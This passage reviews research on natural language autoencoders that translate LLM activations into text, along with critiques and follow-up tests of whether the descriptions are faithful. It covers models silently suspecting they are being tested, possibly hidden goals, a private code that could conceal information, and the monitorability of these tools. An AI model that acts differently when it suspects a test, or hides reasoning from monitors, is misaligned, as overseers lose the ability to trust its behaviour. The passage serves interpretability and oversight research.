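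Li and colleagues rejected the description score as unreliable, while Chanin found it highly repeatable. The most likely explanation is that Chanin tested the repeatability of an average score over many features, in which errors largely cancel out, while Li and colleagues compared the scores of individual features. The scoring procedures also differed. An engineer can probably use the average to compare very different autoencoders but shouldn't rely on the score for a single description.

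### Translating an activation into English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, computes an activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making this activation as close as possible to the original.

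The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − reconstruction error / error of always guessing the average activation

If the reconstruction error is 3 and guessing the average gives an error of 10, the FVE is 0.7.

This goal does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

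During training, the descriptions became more informative. For example, they were more likely to reveal a user's occupation when the context implied it. However, the writing got worse, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. A rising FVE therefore didn't mean that the descriptions were easier to read or more often true.

The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true if they concerned themes rather than details, and also if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

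Several of their hypotheses held up. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model no longer ended on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

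The researchers also searched the descriptions for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, even if it didn't say so. These signs appeared in more than 5 percent of the transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. When the researchers made the tests more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed equally rare.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

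Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

In their example, the first clause of a description is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause. If so, the score would stay the same if the second clause were deleted or replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The table compares these versions with a private code, assuming for simplicity that all four lead to the same reconstruction.

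| Description | Can a person read it? | Does it explain what the activation does? |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry", and the model is softening bad news | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to "sorry" | Yes | No |
| Responds to "sorry", and the model is estimating social class | Yes | No, it misleads |
| Private code | No | Not to a person |

Because the two copies train together, they could develop a private code in which each word stands for some direction in the activation, whatever the word means in English. The reconstructor would then recover the activation perfectly from text that looks like nonsense. A reader would notice this failure of comprehensibility. The false claim about social class, which is a failure of faithfulness, is harder to notice because the text is fluent.

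Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their points. These changes should have disrupted any code that depended on exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly. This is fairly strong evidence that these particular descriptions convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning.

The evidence on the opposite failure is less reassuring. Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments but reinterpreted one from the original paper, in which the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims about related subjects also did more harm than deleting false claims about unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject,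 and that true claims are the closest on average. The rate of false claims stayed steady during training, which fits this view. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

They want researchers to test such claims by intervention. In an earlier experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a "Texas" feature and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had played no part in the answer, the swap would not have changed it. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features need the same kind of check, because a description can predict when a feature is active by naming something that merely accompanies it.

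The original paper does contain interventions, including the one with the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that there are few other ways to check the descriptions where people most want to use the method, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. They also doubt that the experiments on suspected tests reveal a belief, because an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond to more realistic ones in the same way as a belief would. They are also concerned about how Anthropic presented the method. In *natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, the company promises an understanding of what Claude "thinks but doesn't say", which is a much stronger claim than that the descriptions suggest hypotheses.

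The argument is convincing about the reconstruction score, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong. Šekrst and Geld concede that a clause about the model's purpose can affect the reconstruction. They advise editing that clause and checking whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the clause, which readers should treat as unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model's behavior changes as the clause implies.

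### Tests since the critique

An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports part of the argument. It used the reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The verbalizer's description fitted better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when it was compared with versions of itself in which one claim had been made false, it fitted better only 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference from guessing could be due to chance.

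The reconstructor could hardly detect a false detail, even though it could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. Denamganaï also had another language model reword the descriptions. This barely affected the reconstruction, so a private code in the wording can't explain the failure. The experiment comes from one researcher's draft and covers one pair of trained models. It treated the verbalizer's descriptions as true, although such descriptions often contain errors. It also tested only claims about the conversation, which a reader could have checked against the transcript.

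Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the critique directly. The closest to a reply is *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), since Mossing also worked on the original method. Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge that a good reconstruction can come from either a faithful description or one that repeats the input text. They trained new versions on a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, and tested whether the descriptions helped with tasks with known answers.

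Some results favor the method. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had encoded but couldn't report when asked.

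Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the false claims during the last 50 training steps. A language model judged the claims it could check against the text, and training rewarded true ones and penalized false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate with little loss on other tests, although they were less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which makes claims less likely to be false but also less informative.

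Training longer on reconstruction alone didn't solve the problem either. All the test results improved during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation may have crowded out those useful to a reader.

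One of their tests comes close to what Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it concerns the cause of an answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A language model then had to judge, from a description of the activation at the last square, whether the square had influenced the answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped.

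The researchers think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would affect the model's behavior. If they are right, an engineer couldn't answer that question even with a perfectly accurate description of one activation, and would have to change the prompt and run the model again.
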